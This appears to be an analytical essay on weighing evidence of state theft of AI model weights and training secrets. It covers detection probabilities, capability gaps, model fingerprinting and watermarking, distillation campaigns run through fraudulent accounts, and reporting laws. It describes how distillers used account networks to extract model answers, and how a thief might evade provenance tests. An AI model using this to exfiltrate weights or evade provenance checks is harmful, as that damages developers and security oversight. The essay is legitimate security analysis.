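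A company's chance of noticing a state intruder depends heavily on what the intruder takes. A company can keep the multi-terabyte file of weights on a small number of servers and watch everything that leaves them. RAND noted that most people who use the weights at work never need to read the whole file, so a company can also restrict these users to software that makes copying difficult. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its network but doesn't yet enforce the limit in hardware, a level 4 requirement.

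Limiting how fast data can leave a company's servers helps detection because it makes a theft take longer. Suppose a model's weights fill four terabytes and its servers can send out only ten gigabytes a day. Copying the whole file would take 400 days. If the company had a 1% chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, and the days were independent, its chance of noticing at some point would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. These numbers are only illustrative, and it is doubtful that the days would be independent. Monitoring software that can't detect the transfer on the first day probably won't detect it on the 400th either. A network limit also doesn't affect someone who carries the weights out on a hard drive.

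A company has far fewer chances to notice the theft of an algorithmic secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND study, found that such secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The experts who took part thought that even weak attackers could easily exploit human sources and staff lapses. If an employee says too much at a conference, that creates no log entry, so the company's security team could search every machine and never learn of it.

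The study's main recommendation is to give each employee access to fewer secrets. This would make theft harder and might also help with detection, because fewer people could have leaked any secret that turned up elsewhere. But the strictest versions would restrict researchers' travel and conversations, which companies would find hard to accept.

Finding no theft is therefore much better evidence about weights than about algorithmic secrets. A search of a lab's network that finds no intruder barely weakens the claim that China has obtained some secrets. The lack of any publicly known case counts more against the claim by the Harris brothers' insiders that states were regularly stealing weights, since that would mean repeatedly moving terabytes out of well-known servers. It is still possible, especially if the flaw that the former OpenAI researcher described was real.

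AI may make intrusions easier to detect. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in June that AI agents can read large volumes of security data, pick out suspicious patterns and write new detection rules. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An agent could also search old logs for past thefts, if the company had kept them. But Meserole gave no measured detection rates, and he said that hackers linked to China and other states were already using AI agents to break in and steal data.

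### What fifteen quiet years can rule out

A long record without a detected theft also limits how often thefts can be happening. Suppose, for illustration, that five labs have each gone three years without detecting a theft of model weights, for a total of 15 company-years. Suppose too that each would have disclosed any theft it detected, though companies don't always do so.

RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had permanently leaked by early 2024. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, which had both already shared the weights with outsiders. The leaks became known because somebody posted the files online. I leave these cases out because nobody had to break into the companies' own systems, and because a spy service would be unlikely to publish what it stole.

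If detected thefts occur at random, at an average rate of r per company per year, the chance of seeing none in 15 company-years is e^(−15r). When r is 0.2, that chance is about 5%. A higher rate would have produced at least one detected theft more than 95% of the time, so 0.2 is the upper limit on r at 95% confidence. When no thefts are detected, dividing 3 by the number of company-years gives the approximate limit.

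The limit of 0.2 thefts per company per year covers only detected thefts. Dividing it by the probability of detection gives a limit on all thefts. If companies notice one theft in four, that limit is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 thefts per company per year.

| Illustrative detection probability | Upper limit on thefts per company per year | Thefts at that rate over 15 company-years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 3 |
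| 50% | 0.4 | 6 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 12 |
| 10% | 2 | 30 |
| 1% | 20 | 300 |

If the chance of detection is 25%, the clean record doesn't rule out each lab losing its weights about once every 15 months. That rate is close to what the Harris brothers' insiders described, but the clean record isn't evidence for their account.

The calculation also assumes the same risk at every lab in every year. China's motive to steal has probably grown, so years before 2026 with no known breach may be weak evidence about the risk today.

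Further years without a detected theft would lower the upper limit on the theft rate only slowly. With a detection probability of 25%, it would take 120 company-years without a detected theft to bring the limit down to 0.1 thefts per company per year, which is 24 years for five companies. If they raised the detection probability to 90%, and confirmed this with test thefts, they would need less than seven years.

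## Would a theft show outside the company?

A theft the victim never notices can still come to light through what the thief does afterwards. The thief might release a model that is as good as the stolen one, or whose weights or answers match the stolen model's. It might stop paying for work that the theft had made unnecessary. Somebody on the thief's side might talk or end up in court. The lab official who saw no look-alike Chinese model was checking for only one of these signs.

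The chance that a theft would leave a trace outside the company depends on what the thief took and how they used it. A company that sold a stolen model under its own name would be much easier to catch than a spy service that ran the model in private.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

If a Chinese company had the weights of the best American model and offered it to customers, its scores would equal the American ones within days or weeks.

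*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the actual delay for models whose developers publish the weights, as most leading Chinese companies do. For each open-weight model, it gives the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337 against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before.

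The gap was smaller when Kimi came out. Moonshot published the weights 64 days after the matching Claude model appeared, but it had already been selling access for 12 days, so the delay was 52 days. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 on another index at launch, compared with 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

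Open-weight models are further behind on hacking than on general ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6-7 months behind. Epoch AI, the research group where Barry works, had earlier put the average gap in general ability since January at four months.

The British and American government institutes that test AI models examined Kimi's predecessor, Kimi K3, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In the other, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached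 between 28 and 29. The institutes called these results preliminary, and the tests covered only hacking.

A copy of one of those American models should have done about as well as the original. The testers had switched off the filters that normally stop the American models from helping with attacks, and a thief with the weights could also run the model without them. Someone who distils Claude as a customer runs into those filters and will struggle to collect good examples of hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain Kimi's weak results. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, warns against such inferences. A Chinese company with limited resources might have put them into other skills, and the scores would look the same. Either explanation fits Kimi K3 better than a stolen copy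 does.

The gap is much weaker evidence about other kinds of theft. The illustrative figures below assume a 0.8 chance of seeing a gap of roughly this size if there had been no theft.

| What the thief did | Chance of seeing the gap | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A company sold a copy of the best American model | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| A company trained its own models with stolen methods | 0.72 | 0.9 |
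| A spy service ran stolen weights in secret | 0.80 | 1 |

Given these numbers, the gap makes open sale of the best American model far less probable. It doesn't affect the claim about secret use, and it barely affects the claim about stolen methods, because a company with stolen methods might still trail if it had fewer chips. The gap also can't rule out the sale of an older American model, since a thief who released one with a few changes would appear to be a few months behind.

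A small gap is not a sign of theft either. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in 2024. That is close to Kimi's 64 days, and nobody took it as evidence that Meta had stolen from a competitor.

DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, is a harder case. Raschka puts it 130 days behind, which dates the comparison to September 2024, when OpenAI released its first model that worked through problems in long chains of reasoning. OpenAI had kept the details of its training method secret. DeepSeek might have worked out a similar method independently, picked up hints from OpenAI's announcement or obtained a leaked document, and we can't tell which from a score. DeepSeek then published its own method, and other groups reproduced parts of it. This shows that the method works without access to OpenAI's files, but not how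 DeepSeek first arrived at it.

### Matching one model to another

A company that suspects a rival of selling its model can most directly check by comparing the two models' weights, which are more specific evidence than equal ability. Developers start training from random numbers, so two teams that work separately end up with very different weights even if they use the same data. But someone who copies a model and trains it further usually changes the weights only slightly. A thief can rearrange the weights without affecting the model's answers, so researchers also compare quantities that stay the same when the weights are rearranged.

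The owner can also plant a watermark in advance, such as a secret phrase that triggers an odd reply. If a rival's model gives the same reply, it is probably a copy. However, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that planting a watermark requires expensive retraining and may make the model worse. A fingerprint, by contrast, relies on quirks the model already has.

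*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) points out that the owner usually has full access to its own model but may be able to reach the suspect model only by sending it questions. The owner can check more when the suspect is an open-weight Chinese model such as Kimi. Anthropic can download Kimi's weights and compare them with Claude's, but outsiders can't because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret. If a Chinese company published the weights of a lightly altered Claude, it would give Anthropic evidence of the theft.

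Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, developed a fingerprint test that looks for shared mistakes when the investigator can only ask questions. The investigator gives the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, repeating each with the answers in different positions, and keeps those on which it reliably and confidently picks the same wrong answer. From these, the investigator chooses the best 40, favouring questions on which an unrelated model doesn't make the same mistake. The investigator then asks the suspect model these 40 questions and counts how often it gives the original's answers. In one example, a model derived from the original agreed with it on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model agreed on 10.

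Across 770 pairs of models, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Four older methods identified between 7% and 19% at the same false alarm rate. They did much better when the researchers questioned every model in the same raw format, and the best then identified about 82%.

At these error rates, a match multiplies the odds that two models are related by about 88, and a failure to match divides them by about eight. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that a suspect model is a copy. A match would raise that to only about 47%, because false alarms would be about as common as correct matches. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should accuse a company based on this test alone.

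The researchers tested models with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file), far fewer than the best models have. They also assumed that the suspect's owner wasn't trying to evade the test, but a state that had stolen a model might well try. The best models get most of these exam questions right, so an investigator would probably need harder questions to find enough mistakes.

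Similar answers may also come from similar training data. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the openings of 250 sentences and recorded the 20 words or word fragments that each model ranked as likeliest to come next. They scored each pair of models by the share of all listed items that appeared on both models' lists. Pairs with no known connection averaged 0.22, pairs that shared the same original weights averaged 0.39, and pairs trained on identical data without shared weights averaged 0.48. After correction for shared vocabulary, the last two averages were nearly equal, at 0.33 and 0.35. Each of those two averages comes from only three pairs, though Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in models that other organisations had trained on one common dataset.

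This matters for accusations of theft because distillation also makes models similar. A company that trains on millions of Claude's answers will probably end up with a model that resembles Claude, even without access to Claude's weights. In *TokenPrint*, one of DeepSeek's smaller distilled models resembled another distilled model more than it resembled the model it had started from. The two distilled models had learned from the same teacher's answers but had different starting weights. Similar outputs can therefore justify a closer look at a suspect model, but they can't establish that somebody stole the weights.

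### Pangu and Qwen

A dispute between supporters and critics of Huawei in July 2025 shows how hard such a question can be to settle even with both models available. Huawei had just published the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE. An anonymous group called HonestAGI then posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub and claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch.

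HonestAGI looked at the part of each model that determines which earlier words matter for the next one, which is repeated in many layers. For each layer, the group calculated how widely the weights were spread around their average, giving each model a profile from first layer to last. The profiles of Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The group said this was far too high to be a coincidence.

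Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation within days, saying it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model and that Pangu had important innovations of its own. The lab acknowledged using some open-source code from others, but said it had followed the licences and labelled the code properly. Defenders of Huawei said HonestAGI's method also gave high scores to pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying. But an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu said the team had copied.

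The strength of the 0.927 correlation as evidence of copying depends on how often unrelated models score that high, and the two sides never agreed on this. The evidence is strong if one unrelated pair in a thousand scores above 0.9, but weak if one in five does. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* criticizes most existing tests for relying on cut-offs chosen by experience. Neither the correlation nor Huawei's denial establishes whether Huawei copied Qwen.

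Nobody needed to break into Alibaba to get Qwen's weights, which it had already published under a licence that let others build on them, so the dispute was about honesty and credit. Because both models' weights were public, anyone could repeat HonestAGI's calculation and try it on other models. But if OpenAI announced that a Chinese model matched the secret weights of GPT-6 Astra, the public would have to trust OpenAI or an auditor with access to both sets of weights.

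### A campaign with stated evidence

In the distillation accusations, by contrast, the accusers said what they had detected and who was responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

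Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

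But Anthropic withheld most of what an outsider would need to check this. It published an approximate version of one prompt, but no logs, IP addresses or account names. Publishing the technical details would have shown the distillers what to change. Anthropic did share them with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of the account. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the three companies' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", though Anthropic could not measure them precisely. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the Chinese government had directly coordinated the campaigns.

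The accusations grew over the summer. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, and in July, shortly after Kimi K3 came out, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, but OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT.

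On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It listed the American models the companies had used and the skills they were after, and described how they had bought access through resellers. The agencies said this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. The advisory's lists are conclusions, published without the requests or account records behind them.

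The advisory is specific enough that readers can check some of its details, and one looks wrong. It says that DeepSeek distilled American models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, eight months after R1. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions, in which case only the dates are wrong. The advisory also claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. This is possible, but the two releases were only 37 days apart, so Moonshot would have had little time. It could have used the data in the last stages of training.

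China denied the accusations. Moonshot had said earlier that K3's improvement came from the company's original design and that the model wasn't a distilled copy, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). 佘 lists several features of the design, including a new way of handling attention, and argues that Moonshot plainly didn't get them by distillation. This is a good argument about those features, because a model's answers don't reveal its internal design. But Moonshot could have designed the model itself and still trained it partly on Claude's answers.

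The accusers disagree with other experts about how much distillation helped. The agencies call it the "critical core" of these companies' development and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Toner told the Senate in April that distillation can't capture a whole model and is probably not the main reason Chinese companies keep up. CNAS explains that to measure its effect properly, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that they don't have.

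CNAS thinks the effect is large. It cites an estimate that the exchanges Anthropic reported contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). CNAS argues that even when split among the three companies, this is far more than the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of R1's training. However, DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, its share would be only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens. CNAS's comparison therefore works for MiniMax and Moonshot but not for DeepSeek, at least on the campaigns that Anthropic detected.

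If distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, blocking it should make Chinese models fall further behind. 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro improved after the American companies strengthened their defences. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's delay at release fell from 95 days for K3 to 64 days for K3.1 Pro. This counts somewhat against the agencies' view, but Moonshot may have trained on answers it had already collected, and the new defences may not have worked well.

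### What heavy distillation suggests about stolen weights

A Chinese company that had Claude's weights could generate as many answers as it liked on its own machines, without paying resellers or replacing banned accounts. It could also read the model's full reasoning, which American companies often hide from customers. But Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning from the outside. And when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This behaviour suggests that neither company had the weights.

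Heavy distillation is fairly good evidence that a company doesn't have the weights, but a shortage of chips weakens it. CNAS notes that distillation lets Chinese companies use American computing power and save their own. A company with stolen weights would have to run a huge model on its own scarce chips to produce the same answers, so it might keep buying some of them from Anthropic. It might also have the weights of an old model and want answers from the new one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of heavy distillation is 0.9 for a company without the weights and 0.3 for a company with them. Seeing heavy distillation would then divide the odds that the company has the weights by three.

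Spending is even harder to interpret. DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million for training V3 seemed suspiciously low to many people. The American agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The figure also covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. Stolen methods could make training cheaper, but so could good engineering. A low published budget is therefore poor evidence of theft unless outsiders know what it includes.

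A more serious reply is that a Chinese spy service may have the weights and be keeping them from the companies. It might want to study an American model for weaknesses, or use it for hacking. Sharing the weights with Moonshot would mean trusting many more people with the secret, and if Moonshot then published a model based on them, Anthropic might recognise it. The companies would carry on distilling as they do now, so their behaviour is almost no evidence of whether a spy service has the weights.

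Someone who replies that China has stolen the weights but kept them from its companies can no longer cite those companies' rapid progress as a sign of theft, because that progress must have come from elsewhere. The reply also can't be more probable than the broader claim that China has stolen the weights, because it adds a condition.

The distillers' behaviour is also weak evidence about whether anyone has stolen algorithmic secrets. A company that had learned an American training method, as the Harris brothers think Chinese companies have, would still need training data and might distil Claude to get it.

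### Evidence from inside the thief's organisation

Outsiders would probably discover the secret use of stolen weights only through someone involved in it or through intercepted messages. Soviet telegrams exposed Klaus Fuchs. In an AI theft, the equivalent evidence might come from a defector who had worked with the model, or from a copy of the weights on a server that American intelligence had broken into.

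If the weights had reached a company, many engineers would have to work with them, and some might talk. CNAS cites people in China who have spoken publicly about distillation. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice was widespread. People would be more careful about discussing stolen weights, since stealing them is a more serious crime than distillation. If a small team inside a spy service held the weights, fewer people could leak, and they would have stronger reasons not to.

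Court cases can provide better evidence, because a defendant gets to challenge it. The trial of Linwei Ding produced a detailed record of what he copied and when, and his lawyers forced prosecutors to defend the claim that he had meant to help China. But hackers who work for a foreign state rarely stand trial. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for breaking into American companies, and none of them has appeared in an American court. An indictment like that is only the prosecutors' account, though it lists names, dates and stolen files, which is much more than the public has about any theft of model weights.

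## Evidence that companies and governments hold back

Companies and agencies can know about a theft for months before an indictment makes it public. Google learned how much Linwei Ding had copied soon after he resigned in December 2023, and the FBI searched his home in January 2024. The public first heard of the case in March, when prosecutors charged him.

When outsiders hear of no theft, there may have been none, the company may have missed one, or someone may have noticed one and not published it. People often treat an unpublished theft as an unnoticed one, as Ladish did with the leaked NSA target lists. The difference matters because a theft that someone noticed is already in their files, so a reporter, a court or a regulator could reveal it without a new search. Such a theft also isn't evidence that the thief was skilled enough to escape notice.

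Suppose, for illustration, that half of 200 companies suffer a theft, that companies notice half of all thefts, and that they publish one in five of those they notice. Then 100 companies have had no theft, 50 have had one without noticing, 40 have noticed one and kept quiet, and 10 have announced one. The public hears of no theft at 190 companies, but 90 of those, or 47%, have had one. Security staff have found no theft at 150 companies, and 50 of those, or 33%, have had one. A security team finding no theft is therefore much better evidence that none happened than the public hearing of none.

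An outsider therefore has to multiply the detection probability in the earlier formulas by the chance that a lab publishes a theft it has detected. The example of five labs with three clean years each assumed that they would disclose every theft they detected. With a 25% chance of detection, that record ruled out rates above 0.8 thefts of weights per lab per year. If labs published only one in five of the thefts they detected, it would rule out only rates above 4.

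### OpenAI's unannounced breach

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The fullest account is The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the *New York Times* report that made the breach public. It relies on two people familiar with the incident, who said that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

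Executives told the staff about the hack at a company meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the two sources, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security.

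They may have been right about the hacker, but the report doesn't explain how they knew. Identifying who is behind an intrusion is difficult, and the FBI, which could have compared this one with others, had no chance to help.

Some employees worried that China could do the same. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company accused him of leaking other information, but that its real motive was political. A spokesperson said his concerns did not lead to his departure. Aschenbrenner alluded to the breach on a podcast, and the *Times* published the details on 4 July 2024.

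Outsiders could have inferred very little during the fifteen months between the staff meeting and the *Times* report. Anyone who took the lack of news to mean that nobody had broken into OpenAI would have been wrong. During the same period, in March 2024, Andreessen claimed that China had fully penetrated every lab. He was right that OpenAI's security was weak, but its executives knew of only one breach, and as far as they could tell, China was not behind it.

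The case also gives a rough idea of how long such a secret can last. OpenAI had several hundred employees at the time, and they kept the details out of the press for more than a year but less than two. Between 2022 and early 2024, anonymous insiders told Gladstone that states were regularly stealing model weights. If many of their colleagues knew of such thefts, a detailed account of at least one should probably have appeared by now, so the lack of one counts somewhat against their claim. It counts for much less if only a few security staff knew.

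OpenAI was more forthcoming in October 2024, when it announced that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to its staff. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said its defences had stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate accounts. OpenAI chose to disclose this failed attack, whereas the successful one became public through the *Times*. The company may have become more open after that story. But if companies generally publicise the attacks they stop and keep quiet about the others, the public record will make their defences look better than they are.

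### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to speak

A company that announces a theft risks lawsuits and may lose customers and investors. It may also weaken its case against the thief, because American law protects a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Telling the government privately carries some of the same risk, because the information could become public. Meserole, whose industry group runs a confidential channel for its six member companies to share information about threats, asked Congress for clearer guidance on when information that companies volunteer to agencies may be made public.

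Investigators may also hold back evidence so that they can watch an intruder. In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, looked into a 75-cent error in the accounts and found a hacker. He let the hacker carry on for most of a year while telephone companies traced the calls to a West German who was selling what he found to the KGB. Stoll published his account in 1988.

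Intelligence agencies have to protect their sources too. The Soviet telegrams that exposed Theodore Hall, the Los Alamos spy, could have helped convict him, but prosecutors would have had to reveal in court that America could read them.

But a company or an agency can also gain from announcing a theft. Buchanan pointed out that a hacked company looks less careless if it blames a powerful state. Accusations can also support a case for new rules or more money. OpenAI made its distillation accusation in a letter, cited by Toner, to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. After describing Chinese acquisition, Lohn asked for more staff at CISA and the NSA and more money for the bureau that polices chip exports. Lohn works at a university and wouldn't receive that money, but an agency that would has a reason to bring such cases to Congress.

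These motives make some thefts much more likely to become public than others. US states require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, and contracts with business customers often require similar notice. Neither duty applies when a spy reads about a training method in an internal chat. The public record therefore probably overrepresents thefts of customer data by criminals and underrepresents thefts of algorithmic secrets.

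### "Officials know more than they can say"

Officials who warn about Chinese theft sometimes add that they can't reveal the evidence. Their warnings deserve some weight, because they have intercepted messages and informants that the public lacks. For weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials correctly warned that an invasion was coming, although they withheld most of their evidence and were doubted by many journalists and some allied governments.

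But officials can misread secret evidence, and the public may get a slanted version of it. In October 2002 American agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons and a public one. The classified estimate included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version left out this dissent and many of the analysts' hedges, so citizens who relied on it were given a more certain judgment than the agencies had reached.

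Secrecy can also outlast its purpose. By 1949 Soviet spies had told Moscow that Americans were reading its telegrams, yet the American government kept the decrypts from its own public until 1995.

Aschenbrenner's case shows how deference can go wrong even when the speaker has inside knowledge. A reader of his June 2024 essay might have suspected, correctly, that he knew of something unpublished. We now know that he had in mind an intrusion that OpenAI's executives blamed on a private individual. A reader who assumed that he was hinting at a Chinese theft would have given his inside knowledge too much weight.

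How much a warning should count depends on how often officials would give it if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that an official whose job is to warn would say the labs had been penetrated 80% of the time if they had been, and 40% of the time if they hadn't. His statement then doubles the odds, which raises a 50% probability of penetration to 67%. If agencies making a formal joint assessment would reach the same conclusion 60% of the time when it was true and only 10% of the time when it was false, their assessment would raise that 50% to 86%. Agencies can do several things to give their warnings this greater weight without exposing a source.

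Governments can state how confident they are and where their agencies disagree without revealing their sources. In August 2021, a declassified American summary on the origin of COVID-19 reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure, with low confidence. One agency leaned towards a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others could not settle on either explanation. The summary named no informants, but readers could tell that the secret evidence was not decisive. No comparable public assessment covers the theft of model weights. The closest is the September 2026 advisory on distillation, in which three agencies jointly said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

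An indictment commits prosecutors to names and dates, but they need to show a grand jury only probable cause. Charges can fail before final judgment, as the espionage counts against Linwei Ding did.

Outsiders with security clearances can also read the evidence and report on whether it supports the claim. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this well for the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. Toner describes a similar arrangement in which an independent auditor works on a company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement. She proposes it for information about AI risks, but it would also suit breach records. An auditor could confirm that a lab had found no theft of weights in a given year, and describe how it had searched, without publishing anything useful to a thief.

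### What companies must now report

New laws in two American states require AI companies to report some incidents, but usually not the theft of a leading model's weights.

Under California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. Both laws also require developers to report catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But the harm has to come from something the model does, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. A spy's copying of weights worth several billion dollars would not meet that test.

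The European rules are broader but less clear. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The European Commission's (2025) code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". Its glossary defines exfiltration as access to the weights or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. An ordinary theft of weights fits this definition, and the code does not require physical harm for such a breach to be reportable.

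| Rule | Is theft of weights enough? | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if it causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary, from 1 January 2027 |
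| New York's RAISE Act | Only if it causes death or injury | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | An anonymised yearly summary, from 1 January 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, on its most natural reading | 5 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No provision for publishing reports |

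The European wording could give a reluctant company two grounds for not reporting a theft. Under the code, companies report a breach when the "involvement of their model" led to it, a phrase that fits a model used for hacking better than a stolen model. Also, where the Act defines a term, its definition takes precedence over the code's. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company could argue that copying a file does none of these. The guidance doesn't settle whether that argument holds, because it covers a different duty, for high-risk AI systems.

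The code's specific mention of weights is still strong evidence that its drafters meant to cover the theft of weights, and a signatory would take a risk by failing to report such a theft. But signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties only since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). To encourage reporting, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out.

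Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states exempt the individual reports from their public records laws. The yearly summaries must also leave out anything that would compromise national security or a developer's cybersecurity, which could exclude much of what an outsider would want to know about a state theft. Neither state's first summary was due by December 2026, so outsiders can't yet see how detailed the summaries will be.

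None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report its 2023 breach, the best-known theft of algorithmic secrets from an AI company. The hacker didn't reach the weights, and nobody was hurt. In Europe, OpenAI might have had to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach, but only if one of its models had been involved.

Since December 2023, a separate American rule has required publicly traded companies to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security. The rule covers Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, but each decides for itself whether a stolen training method is material.

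Lohn called the incident reporting requirements in the two state laws "generic" and suggested that CISA might be able to order AI companies to report breaches without a new federal law.

The newest promise to share alerts about serious incidents is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In October, President Emmanuel Macron of France had named faster sharing of such alerts as one of three priorities from talks with governments and AI companies, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The call is a diplomatic statement with no deadlines, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as too weak. Even if the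 signatories keep their promise, the public will not learn of an alert passed between governments and companies unless somebody publishes it.

### What a quiet year would tell an outsider

If California's first summary lists no incidents, that will be almost no evidence about whether state theft has occurred (its likelihood ratio will be very close to 1). The summary would look the same if California developers had discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied all of their models, as long as nobody had been hurt.

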